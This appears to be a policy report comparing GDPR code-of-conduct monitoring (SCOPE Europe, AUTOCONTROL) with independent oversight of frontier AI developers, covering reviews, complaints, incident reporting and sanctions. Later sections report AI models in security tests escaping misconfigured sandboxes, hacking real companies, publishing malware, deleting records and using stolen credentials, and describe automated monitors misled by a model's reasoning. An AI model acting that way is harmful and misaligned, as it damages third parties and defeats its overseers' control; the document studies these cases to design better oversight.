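Every service in the code has to follow the same rules. The three levels of compliance differ only in who stands behind the evidence.

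| Level | Evidence | Register entries, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider's own review, documents and answers | 0 |
| 2 | The same, with independent certificates or audits for some controls | 33 |
| 3 | Independent certificates or audits for all controls | 3 |

Outside auditors have examined more of a Level 3 service than of a Level 2 service. Customers could easily assume that the Level 3 service also protects data better, which may be true, but the level doesn't show it.

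The code recommends certificates but does not require them, to accommodate small and medium-sized providers. Yet no provider in the register relies only on its own evidence. Small firms without certificates may find the code too expensive, or may not want to advertise that they are at the lowest level.

The register's 36 entries belong to about 23 companies, if SAP's ten brands count as one company and those of Salesforce, Oracle and Cisco are combined in the same way. SCOPE Europe announced a total of more than 1,750 services for the end of 2025, which would average roughly 75 per company. Most of the companies are large firms such as Google, IBM and Microsoft, so the code is better evidence about monitoring big technology companies than one would conclude from the number of services alone.

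### How Azure reuses its security certificate

Microsoft's cloud platform Azure was at Level 2 in SCOPE Europe's *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2021) and remained there in the latest renewal, described in SCOPE Europe's *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2026). The listed Azure services range from virtual machines to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. The code covers how that service handles customers' personal data, not whether the models are dangerous.

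Microsoft confirmed that its technical, organisational and contractual arrangements had not changed materially since the previous year. It provided a comparison of the old and new service lists and confirmed that the added services were under the same arrangements as the rest. SCOPE Europe then examined 27 controls in depth, 26 of them from the code's data protection section.

Microsoft cited its ISO 27001 certificate for the section on IT security. SCOPE Europe verified that the certificate would remain valid for the whole period and covered all the declared services. It considered the certificate adequate, so it did no further in-depth checks. The code also requires SCOPE Europe to confirm that the certificate's auditors assessed the matching controls and reported on them in enough detail. Microsoft's *EU Cloud Code of Conduct* page lists two further certificates supporting the Level 2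 status, ISO 27701 for privacy management and ISO 27018 for privacy in the cloud.

Reusing certificates is sensible because a renewal fee that starts at 3,000 euros could not pay for a new security audit of Azure, and a new audit would make Microsoft's engineers show a second team what they had just shown the first. But SCOPE Europe inherits any mistake the certificate's auditors made. A customer who sees both an ISO certificate and the code's compliance mark may also think that two bodies independently examined Azure's security, although the second relied mostly on the first.

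An AI monitor could use certificates in a similar way for part of its work. Developers usually promise in their safety frameworks to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Existing auditors know how to examine this kind of information security. But no certificate shows that a developer has competently tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI systems, covers how a company organises its AI work, and a company could meet it with weak tests. A monitor would have to examine the testing itself, which is the most expensive part of the work.

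### What the public learns from an assessment

SCOPE Europe's procedures require each public report to describe the general method, the level of compliance, the controls or sections covered and the overarching findings. Most of the 2026 Azure report's 16 pages list services or explain the general procedure, and the findings take up less than two pages.

Those findings are largely what Microsoft "indicated" or "confirmed". For example, Microsoft confirmed that all its employees and contractors have appropriate confidentiality obligations before they process customers' data. SCOPE Europe adds that Microsoft's answers were detailed, arrived on time and "never created any impression of intentional non-transparency". This is useful, but it describes how Microsoft behaved during the assessment more than how it protects data.

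The findings omit much that customers would want to know. One of the 27 controls, 5.13.A, covers telling customers about data breaches. The report has no finding on it, so a hospital can't learn how many hours Microsoft allows itself to give notice or whether SCOPE Europe looked at a real breach. The report also doesn't give a separate result for each control or mention anything Microsoft had to correct. There may have been nothing to correct, since a company with Microsoft's resources and five years in the code should be well prepared.

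A clean report would be easier to interpret if SCOPE Europe published how often it refuses a service. Its *Reflecting on 3 Years as an Accredited Monitoring Body* has no figures on refusals, corrections or breaches, and none of the other monitors described in the previous section has a published record of violations that would make up for this. The register doesn't help, because refused services never enter it. Suppose one monitor receives 100 declarations and refuses 40, while another receives 60 and accepts them all. Both registers would list 60 services, and customers could not tell which monitor was strict.

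A monitor could easily fix this by publishing a yearly table of how many declarations it received, how many were refused, corrected before acceptance or withdrawn, and which controls providers most often failed. The table would not need to name companies. AI has only a few developers, so readers could guess which one had failed. To prevent this, the monitor could publish results by control and combine several years.

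### Scoring AI developers from what they publish

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) scored sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit only for what a company had disclosed publicly. Seven of the companies made the original commitments in July 2023, and nine joined later. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

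A zero meant that the company had published nothing that earned credit. It might still guard its weights extremely well and have good reasons not to describe how. A company can also publish an impressive account of security measures that its staff ignore. The scores are therefore reliable measures of compliance mainly for promises to publish something, such as reports on a model's capabilities. For other promises, they show how much evidence the public has, which is useful to know but doesn't establish whether the company complied.

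The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than companies' promises. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range.

These grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, whether or not it promised them. A company could keep all of its modest commitments and still get a D, or break an ambitious one and get a C+. The questionnaire gives the experts some information that isn't on a company's website, but they can't check the answers against internal records. Neither method would have revealed that Anthropic completed a set of evaluations three days late in 2024 if Anthropic had not announced it.

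### What METR learned from non-public evidence

Anthropic regularly publishes a risk report arguing that catastrophic risks from its models are acceptably low. In its August 2026 report, the company rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's argument about this risk.

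METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but made no redactions. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it thought this was mainly because of the limits on what the models could do, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

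Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who had only the public report might have agreed with METR's rating but trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake would become more serious with each new model, because a company can't rely for long on its models having limited capabilities.

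A review based on one document cannot establish whether the document is accurate. METR had much better evidence for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. The section concerned models that can automate AI research and so speed up the development of more dangerous ones. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

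The two conclusions are compatible because a safety framework commits a company to certain actions once a model reaches a threshold, whether or not anyone expects a catastrophe soon. A monitor that reported only "low risk" would have omitted the finding most relevant to whether the company was keeping its commitments.

Readers could not fully trace how METR reached its conclusions from the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Disclosing the redactions is more honest than omitting evidence silently, but the public still has to trust METR's interpretation. METR acknowledges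 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to weigh it.

Non-public evidence had also led METR to criticise Anthropic's previous risk report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) did not think that the February section on automated research adequately supported its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the section, and it published both its original review and an updated one with an appendix on the differences. This practice is worth copying because, if a monitor publishes only its final opinion, readers can't tell whether a company fixed a serious gap at the last minute or never had one.

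Preparing material for a reviewer can also reveal problems before the review begins. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

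### A failure that documents and logs would have hidden

Another disclosure in the August report shows how hard some failures are to detect. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where they converse with models and rate them, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often inadequately.

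A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had a model review every message these people sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a model's safeguards.

A monitor that read Anthropic's policies in 2025 would have learned that the classifiers existed. Sampling the logs would have revealed no failures, because the logs did not include the affected traffic. To check reliably, the monitor would have had to list every route by which people could reach the model and send a test request through each one. That requires access to the company's systems and someone at the company who knows the list is complete.

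METR now has some access of this kind. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same use of internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). It also gave them company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, but it kept the right to redact non-public information from the November reviews, so METR may not be able to publish everything it finds.

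None of this work was a full compliance review. METR mostly assessed whether the risk was as low as Anthropic claimed, which requires a judgement about the future. Checking whether a company kept a commitment is a narrower task, and in some ways easier.

### Reviews of compliance with safety frameworks

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party assess whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and give assurance to people inside and outside the company, but also to bring costs, risks to confidential information and possible damage to the company's reputation. The paper suggests a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each practical question, including who does the review, what reviewers may see and what they disclose.

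The choice of evidence matters most when checking a commitment. Public documents are enough to check whether a developer has published a framework and the reports it promised. Internal documents and interviews can show whether the right people approved a release. Checking claims about how well the tests and safeguards worked requires raw test results and direct access to systems. More access costs more and creates more opportunities for leaks, so a reviewer should have only as much as the commitment requires.

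A company's board needs the complete findings, including embarrassing ones, and so should a regulator with the power to act on them. The public could receive a shorter version that gives a result for every commitment, which the Azure report does not do. Each result should state what kind of evidence supports it. The cloud code's levels are too coarse to separate "met, according to the company" from "met, according to test records the reviewer examined", because a Level 2 service can have both kinds of finding.

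The public version should also disclose who paid, who could edit the text and what the company removed. METR already does much of this. In its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) explained that it had worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR signed off on it. Readers who know this will weigh the wording differently than if the company could not have edited it.

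### When to review: an example with six releases

A thorough review can still come too late. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months and keeps them all on sale, and a monitor reviews the company once, at month twelve. By then the six models have been in use for 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 months, an average of five months before anyone outside the company has checked whether the developer tested them as promised.

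More frequent reviews shorten the wait, but each extra review shortens it by less than the one before. The waits in the table exclude the time a review takes, so a month-long review would add a month for each model.

| Reviews a year | Timing | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 12 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2 | Months 6 and 12 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 4 | Months 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 1 month | 2 months |
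| 6 | At every release | None | None |

If a full review takes 60 working days of expert time, a second review each year adds 60 days and cuts the average wait by three months. Moving from four reviews a year to six adds 120 days and saves only one month. On these figures, two reviews a year look like the best choice, unless a single bad release could do so much damage that even a short wait is unacceptable.

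That exception is the strongest reason to review every release. A monitor that finishes before a model goes on sale can stop the developer from breaking its decision rule, but one that arrives at month twelve can only report the breach. By then, five of the six models will already be off the market if each new model replaces the one before.

Release reviews, however, tend to be hurried. Six reviews sharing the same yearly budget of 60 days would get ten days each. METR had ten business days of API access to test Mythos 5.1, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Its June review of Mythos 5 used a deliberately minimal set of tasks. METR (2026) judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but its tests alone could not put an upper limit on the model's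 capabilities. Each extra week of review also delays a product, so the developer has a reason to press for speed.

A slower review can be out of date by the time it appears. The August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR published its more thorough review of the section on automated research on 5 November, almost four months after that date, and had already assessed Mythos 5.1 by then.

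Reviews triggered by a model's release would miss models used only inside the company. The risk report disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release, although it was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Such models can still cause harm by writing flawed code, evading controls or helping to build their successors. A model that is released may also have been used inside the company for some time beforehand. If that period were two months for each model in the example, the average wait would rise from five months to seven under the yearly review, and from zero to two under release reviews.

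METR has tried assessing whole companies instead. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a four-week window. In a progress report to its supporters that June, METR (2026) called such periodic assessments much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. METR has an interest in these assessments because it would presumably carry out many of them, but Model 2 supports its argument.

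When Microsoft adds services to Azure, SCOPE Europe can accept the company's confirmation that they work under the same arrangements as the old ones, because the cloud code mostly covers security and contracts that the services share. A new AI model, however, may run on the same computers and under the same contracts as its predecessor and still have much more dangerous capabilities. A developer should therefore not be able to extend last year's result to a new model by confirming that nothing material has changed.

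A workable schedule would combine two full reviews a year with a short check whenever a model goes on sale or enters wide internal use. The short check would cover the dates, test settings, complete results and release decision. A monitor can verify most of these quickly if the commitments are specific enough. The full reviews would cover the quality of the tests, the monitoring of internal models and whether the safeguards work on every access route. If each model had one short check lasting ten days, the developer in the example would need 180 days of expert time a year, three times as much as for a single annual review. Each model that stayed inside the company would add another ten days. This work would be expensive for a non-profit, but would cost little compared with what a frontier developer spends on training a model.

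## Handling complaints and incident reports

Even if a monitor fully reviews a company twice a year, the company can break a commitment months before the next review. GDPR codes partly address this by taking complaints from customers and the public. The law separately requires companies to report their own data breaches to the authorities, and AI developers now have similar duties for some incidents. Complaints are unlikely to help an AI monitor much, because those affected may not notice an incident. When AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, at least two of the companies did not notice until the developer contacted them.

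### A complaint under the EU Cloud Code

Article 41(2)(c) of the GDPR requires every monitoring body to have a public complaints procedure, but it sets no deadline and leaves the details to the monitor and the authority that accredits it.

Suppose a cloud provider waits three weeks before telling a clinic about a data breach. Section 7.8 of the 2020 version of the EU Cloud Code encourages the clinic to seek a solution with the provider first. If they can't agree, the clinic can complain to SCOPE Europe, free of charge unless the complaint is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A patient or a competing cloud company could also complain, and anyone may complain anonymously. According to the EU Cloud CoC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the complaint must concern a service in the public register and a requirement of the code. If the clinic used one of the provider's unlisted services, it would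 have to go to the data protection authority instead.

SCOPE Europe's *Complaint Procedure* (2021) requires the clinic to describe the facts and the specific conduct it objects to. SCOPE Europe's assessment staff check the complaint and may ask the clinic questions. SCOPE Europe's *Rules of Procedure* (2021) normally allow four weeks for a reply, but the cloud code shortens this to two. If the clinic stops answering after a warning, SCOPE Europe dismisses the complaint. It must still inform the authority, and it must assess the service if the clinic's information raises reasonable doubts. This rule is sensible because a complainant may lose interest or settle privately while the provider continues the same conduct.

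An anonymous complainant can't answer questions, so the staff have to rely on public information. If the staff can identify a possible breach but not when or how it happened, the Complaints Committee decides whether they should investigate further.

Three members of that committee, which is part of SCOPE Europe, normally decide the case. They can read all the assessment staff's documents and consult outside experts, and they take a statement from the provider. They aim to decide within three months of receiving the complaint and must give the clinic reasons if they need longer. Until they decide, the provider may keep using the code's compliance mark. The assessment staff can also refer a suspected breach to the committee without a complaint.

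If the committee upholds the complaint, the provider pays the cost of handling it and may face a sanction. The clinic learns the outcome but receives no compensation under the code. If the committee rejects the complaint, SCOPE Europe must remind the clinic that it can still complain to the authority.

The authority receives the main facts and reasons for every committee decision. The public normally learns of a case only if the committee publishes it as a sanction or considers it vital for interpreting the code. In the second situation, SCOPE Europe may publish a paraphrased summary.

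The procedure seems fair to a clinic that has a late breach notice on file. It would help the clinic's patients much less, since few of them would know which cloud company stores their records, let alone that it has joined a code of conduct.

### Three thousand complaints about advertising

SCOPE Europe's staff must compile complaint statistics and present them to the committee each year. The procedure also calls for publishing them where the law, the accreditation or the code requires it, or where publication is "necessary for a trusted monitoring". But SCOPE Europe's review of its first four years as an accredited monitor mentions complaint handling without giving figures, and the code's complaints page has none either. Customers therefore can't tell how many complaints the code's services have attracted.

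AUTOCONTROL, the Spanish advertising association, has released much more information. Its code on the use of personal data in advertising dates from 2020, and in January 2023 the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, approved a new mediation route for complaints. In a 2024 application for a prize from the authority, AUTOCONTROL reported more than 3,000 complaints under the code since the start of 2023, against about 80 members. It also reported that more than 70 per cent of mediations ended in agreement and that 82 per cent of complainants were very satisfied with its mediation.

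People use the route to complain about unwanted marketing calls and messages, cookies and advertising profiles, among other things. The company has 15 working days to respond, and mediation must end within 30 working days. CEC España's *España agiliza la resolución de reclamaciones en materia de publicidad* (2023) gives the limit as 30 days, which readers could take to mean calendar days, a period about two weeks shorter.

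The prize application is hardly neutral evidence, and some of its numbers are imprecise. It gives the number of AUTOCONTROL's reports on website cookies as both "more than 1,000" and "more than 2,000". Its complaint figures, roughly 1,700 a year, are probably good enough to show the scale. The AEPD's *Principales hitos de 2025* reports 30,931 complaints, a 64 per cent increase, which implies that the authority itself received about 18,900 in 2024. The two totals overlap because the authority can pass complaints about members to AUTOCONTROL.

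These referrals probably explain part of the volume of complaints. AUTOCONTROL also sent information about the code to consumer offices in 1,348 municipalities, although its video on a similar service for telecoms complaints had only 1,407 views after about two years. Most importantly, victims of unwanted advertising know they have received it, because the message arrives on their own phones, usually with the company's name on it. They can also attach a screenshot to the complaint.

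An agreement between the company and the complainant doesn't prove that the company has changed its conduct. In one AEPD case file, a man on Spain's advertising opt-out list received a marketing message in October 2023 and complained to AUTOCONTROL, which considered the matter resolved. He says similar messages arrived on four dates between July 2024 and February 2025, despite further complaints to Orange by phone, in a shop and by e-mail. A monitor that counted only settlements would have recorded his case as a success. A monitor could find out how often this happens, with little effort, by following up a sample of settled complaints after six months.

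Complainants can also leave mediation and return to the regulator. In another AEPD file, AUTOCONTROL told the authority on 15 January 2025 that it had closed the case because the complainant wanted to withdraw from mediation, although the company had replied. The authority accepted the complaint nine days later, and its inspectors began inquiries.

### Why a lack of complaints proves little

A monitor may receive few complaints because its members behave well, because its complaints page is hard to find, or because people don't know that a breach has harmed them. Suppose the members of a code break it 1,000 times. If outsiders notice 100 of those breaches, trace 10 to the right company, and know where to complain about one, the monitor will receive a single complaint.

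The monitor can get some idea of which explanation is right by comparing complaints with its own findings. If its inspections keep uncovering breaches that nobody complained about, a year with few complaints is weak evidence that its members behaved well. It could also ask the data protection authority how many complaints the authority received about the same companies. If the monitor published both comparisons, customers would learn much more than they would from the number of complaints alone.

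For AI commitments, the first step in that calculation is the hardest. If a developer skips half of its tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, its customers won't notice, because skipping the tests doesn't change the model's answers to their questions. Users do see some failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, and a monitor should accept complaints about them. But a complaints procedure modelled on AUTOCONTROL's would mostly produce evidence about annoying or offensive answers, and very little about the commitments that matter most.

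### Incidents that companies must report themselves

The company responsible for a system sends incident reports to a public authority, whether or not anyone has complained. Article 33 of the GDPR requires the organisation that controls the data to notify the authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours, whether or not it has joined a code of conduct. Article 33 does not require the organisation to notify the code's monitoring body, which may therefore first learn of a member's breach from the press.

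The GPAI Code's safety chapter, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain comparable duties for AI developers.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it, where feasible | Data protection authority | No general publication, but the organisation must tell affected people if the risk to them is high |
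| GPAI Code | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required |
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | Reports exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
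| New York, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining or reasonably believing that one occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Reports exempt from freedom-of-information law; anonymised yearly summary |

New York gives developers a fifth of the time that California does to report an incident, but what triggers a report matters more than the deadline. Under the GDPR, a company must report a personal data breach that poses some risk to people, even if nobody has yet been harmed. California and New York share a narrow rule on loss of control, so a developer that lost control of a model and regained it the next day would not have to report to either state on that ground if nobody was hurt.

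In all four sets of rules, the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the incident. This is reasonable, since a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, but it means that a company with poor monitoring faces fewer deadlines than one that monitors carefully. The GDPR partly remedies this through separate security rules, which require companies to protect data and allow authorities to penalise those that don't.

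### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first three incidents found, and a fuller assessment in September added a fourth.

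All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

| Model | What it did outside the test | Outsiders who might have noticed |
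|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | The third parties |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | The company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | The public software registry PyPI, the security company and the owners of the other systems |
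| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped on realising that it was real | The company and the operators of the scanned systems |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It identified the last three incidents in the table on 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the firm that had built the test environments, and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, neither of which had detected the intrusion. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

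Anthropic therefore published six days after discovery, which is quick. But the earliest of these three incidents dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone found it. The fourth dated from January, and Anthropic did not find it until August or disclose it until September. Even a 24-hour reporting deadline would have made no difference in the months before discovery.

PyPI came closest to catching an incident at the time, when its automated security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. Those systems could not detect that an AI model had uploaded it during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until July. Other outsiders may have had traces of the attacks in their logs, but the target of an ordinary break-in attempt has little reason to suspect an AI developer's test. Irregular was better placed to notice than any of them because it had built the environments,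 but it did not know about the open connection either.

Anthropic's July account also turned out to be too favourable. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that its July claims had been too strong. It had also presented the research model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign, but when it later reran the model from points in the same episode, the model continued the attack in most runs.

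Publishing early was still the right decision, but a monitor should treat a first report as provisional and require a second one. The GPAI Code, for example, requires updates on unresolved incidents at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

### Which duties applied

Under the GDPR, the attacked companies would have had the duty to notify, as controllers of the stolen data. The Opus 4.7 case is the clearest candidate for this duty, because the model downloaded user data. If the GDPR applied to that company and the data posed a risk to people, the company would have had 72 hours to notify after learning of the breach. For a company that never answered Anthropic's messages, the 72 hours might not have started. The Mythos 5 case might have triggered the same duty, depending on what was in the security company's database. Anthropic's accounts of the other two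 cases don't show whether the models reached personal data.

All four incidents seem to fit the GPAI Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act may not cover them all. For the three found on 24 July, the limit would have expired on 29 July. The Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions, and it is debatable whether that exception covers a simulation accidentally connected to the internet. The internal research model is the hardest to bring under the Act, because the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market.

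None of the four incidents appears to qualify as a critical safety incident under California law, because nobody died or suffered physical injury and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. The same gap in the law excluded OpenAI's case. New York's Act would not have covered any of them yet, and similar incidents in 2027 would probably fall outside it for the same reasons.

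Other developers had similar cases. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed break-ins at three companies, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Google has signed the GPAI Code, so the five-day limit would apply to it if the Code covers such tests. Meta has not signed, so it would only have to follow the AI Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a break-in without serious harm may not count as one. The American state laws would have required a report from either company only if the consequences had been much worse.

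An outside tester did catch one further incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, which gave the model internet access by design. Because the institute was running the test, it could see what the model did and connect it to the right developer, which the attacked companies could not.

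### What an AI monitor needs instead of customer complaints

For a body monitoring AI commitments, the closest equivalent to a dissatisfied customer is an engineer who knows that a colleague skipped a test. SCOPE Europe already accepts anonymous tips, but anonymity offers little protection when only two people knew about the problem. The engineer needs protection from dismissal and from claims for breach of confidentiality.

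Existing laws protect some whistleblowers. California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report serious dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act internally or to a competent authority, and in some circumstances those who go public. A private monitoring body is neither a manager nor a public authority, so an engineer who contacted one directly might have no protection.

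The EU directive allows a company to hire a third party to run its internal reporting channel. A developer could give this job to the monitor, so that reports to the monitor would go through a protected channel. Elsewhere, the monitoring contract could release staff from confidentiality when they speak to the monitor and forbid retaliation. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the 2026 incidents does part of this by permitting employees to share confidential information, but it initially runs for only eight weeks, and a permanent monitor would need this permission to be ongoing.

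Whistleblowers could not have revealed the break-ins in April, because nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about them. The evidence was in the test records, so a monitor also needs access to logs. There are far too many logs for people to read. In Anthropic's second, wider search, an automated first scan for signs of internet access still left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, which would take one person about 400 working years at 100 a day.

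Automated review can miss incidents when it relies on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitoring programs that examine this reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They caught all the main incidents except the Mythos 5 one, where the model's reasoning caused them to classify everything as simulated. Network logs are harder to misread in this way, since a connection to a public internet address is real whatever the model writes about it. A monitor could start by looking for outgoing connections from every environment that the developer describes as offline. It would also have to confirm that the logs are complete, since Anthropic's classifiers and logging had been off for months on its human feedback platforms.

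Outside testers should report incidents to the monitor as well as to the developer. Testing firms depend on developers for contracts and may have signed confidentiality agreements, so developers should have to permit these reports in advance. The AI Security Institute is freer to speak because it is a government body. Testers cannot report incidents they are unaware of, as the Irregular case shows.

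The monitor should also accept reports from companies that do not know who attacked them. SCOPE Europe would reject these reports because its procedure requires a complaint to identify a listed service and a breach of the code. An AI monitor could instead ask for the time of the attack and the internet addresses involved, then compare them with the logs of every developer it monitors. If such a service had existed, the monitor might have traced PyPI's record of a removed package to Anthropic within days. Senate Bill 53 requires California to create a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, but it defines those incidents too narrowly to cover most such attacks.

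Finally, developers should have to report near misses, where a safeguard fails but no serious harm follows. One example is an unexpected internet connection in a test environment meant to be sealed. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by the same partner. If someone had discovered and reported the open connection in January, Anthropic could have checked the partner's other environments before the next three incidents. The danger remains. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, its newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took seriously harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, down from about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

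Under the GDPR, companies must keep an internal record of every personal data breach, including those too minor to notify, and the authority can inspect it. An AI developer could likewise log every near miss but promptly report only those on a short list, such as unplanned internet access, a disabled safeguard or a model using credentials that nobody gave it. A duty to report every anomaly would overwhelm the monitor with trivial reports, and developers would interpret a vague duty as narrowly as they could.

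The developer should also have to search for near misses at fixed intervals, because otherwise it could avoid reporting them by not looking. A search of the test logs within two weeks of each run would have uncovered the April incident by mid-May, if it had covered the right logs.

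## Penalising members and monitoring bodies that fail

When a review, complaint or incident report reveals a breach, someone has to decide what consequences the company will face. Under the GDPR, a monitoring body can penalise its members, and a data protection authority can penalise the monitoring body. Web searches in late 2026 found no published case of either, so it is hard to judge how well these penalties work. The best-documented failure of a private monitor is an older American case involving the privacy seal company TRUSTe.

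### What a monitor can do to a member

Article 41(4) requires a monitor to take "appropriate action" when a member breaks the code, but it names only suspension and exclusion and leaves other measures to the code. In *Monitoring body*, Poland's Personal Data Protection Office describes the monitor's duty as taking the action "provided in the code", so a monitor presumably can't impose fines if its code doesn't mention them.

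Section 7.9 of the EU Cloud Code's 2020 text lists five sanctions. SCOPE Europe's Complaints Panel, the part of the monitoring body that decides complaints, can combine them:

- a formal reprimand that stays private
- a public announcement of the breach, with the facts and reasoning
- temporary or permanent withdrawal of one service's verified status
- temporary or permanent withdrawal of that status from all the provider's services
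- temporary or permanent loss of membership in the code's General Assembly.

The panel must consider how badly the breach of the code could affect people's data, whether the provider acted deliberately or negligently, and whether it has done something similar before. A provider that told a clinic about a data breach three weeks late because of a staffing mistake might get a private reprimand. If it did so again and hid the delay, the panel could announce the breach of the code and suspend the service. The service would then come off the public register, and the provider would have to remove the compliance mark from its website and documents.

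None of the five sanctions is a fine. An excluded member still owes its membership fees for the rest of the 18-month notice period, but at SCOPE Europe's 2024 prices these come to at most 22,500 euros for a large provider, which would hardly matter to Google or Microsoft. The sanctions therefore depend almost entirely on customers caring about them, and customers never learn of a private reprimand.

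Cloud providers also have some influence over how severe the sanctions are. The code's Steering Board, which consists mainly of member companies, may adopt guidelines that match types of breach to sanctions. SCOPE Europe drafts these guidelines, but it has to take the members' expectations into account. It can depart from the guidelines in a particular case if it explains why, and doing so triggers a review of them. Published guidelines make sanctions more predictable and help a monitor resist a large member's requests for special treatment. But it would be safer to have the data protection authority approve them, because the companies on the board may one day be sanctioned under them.

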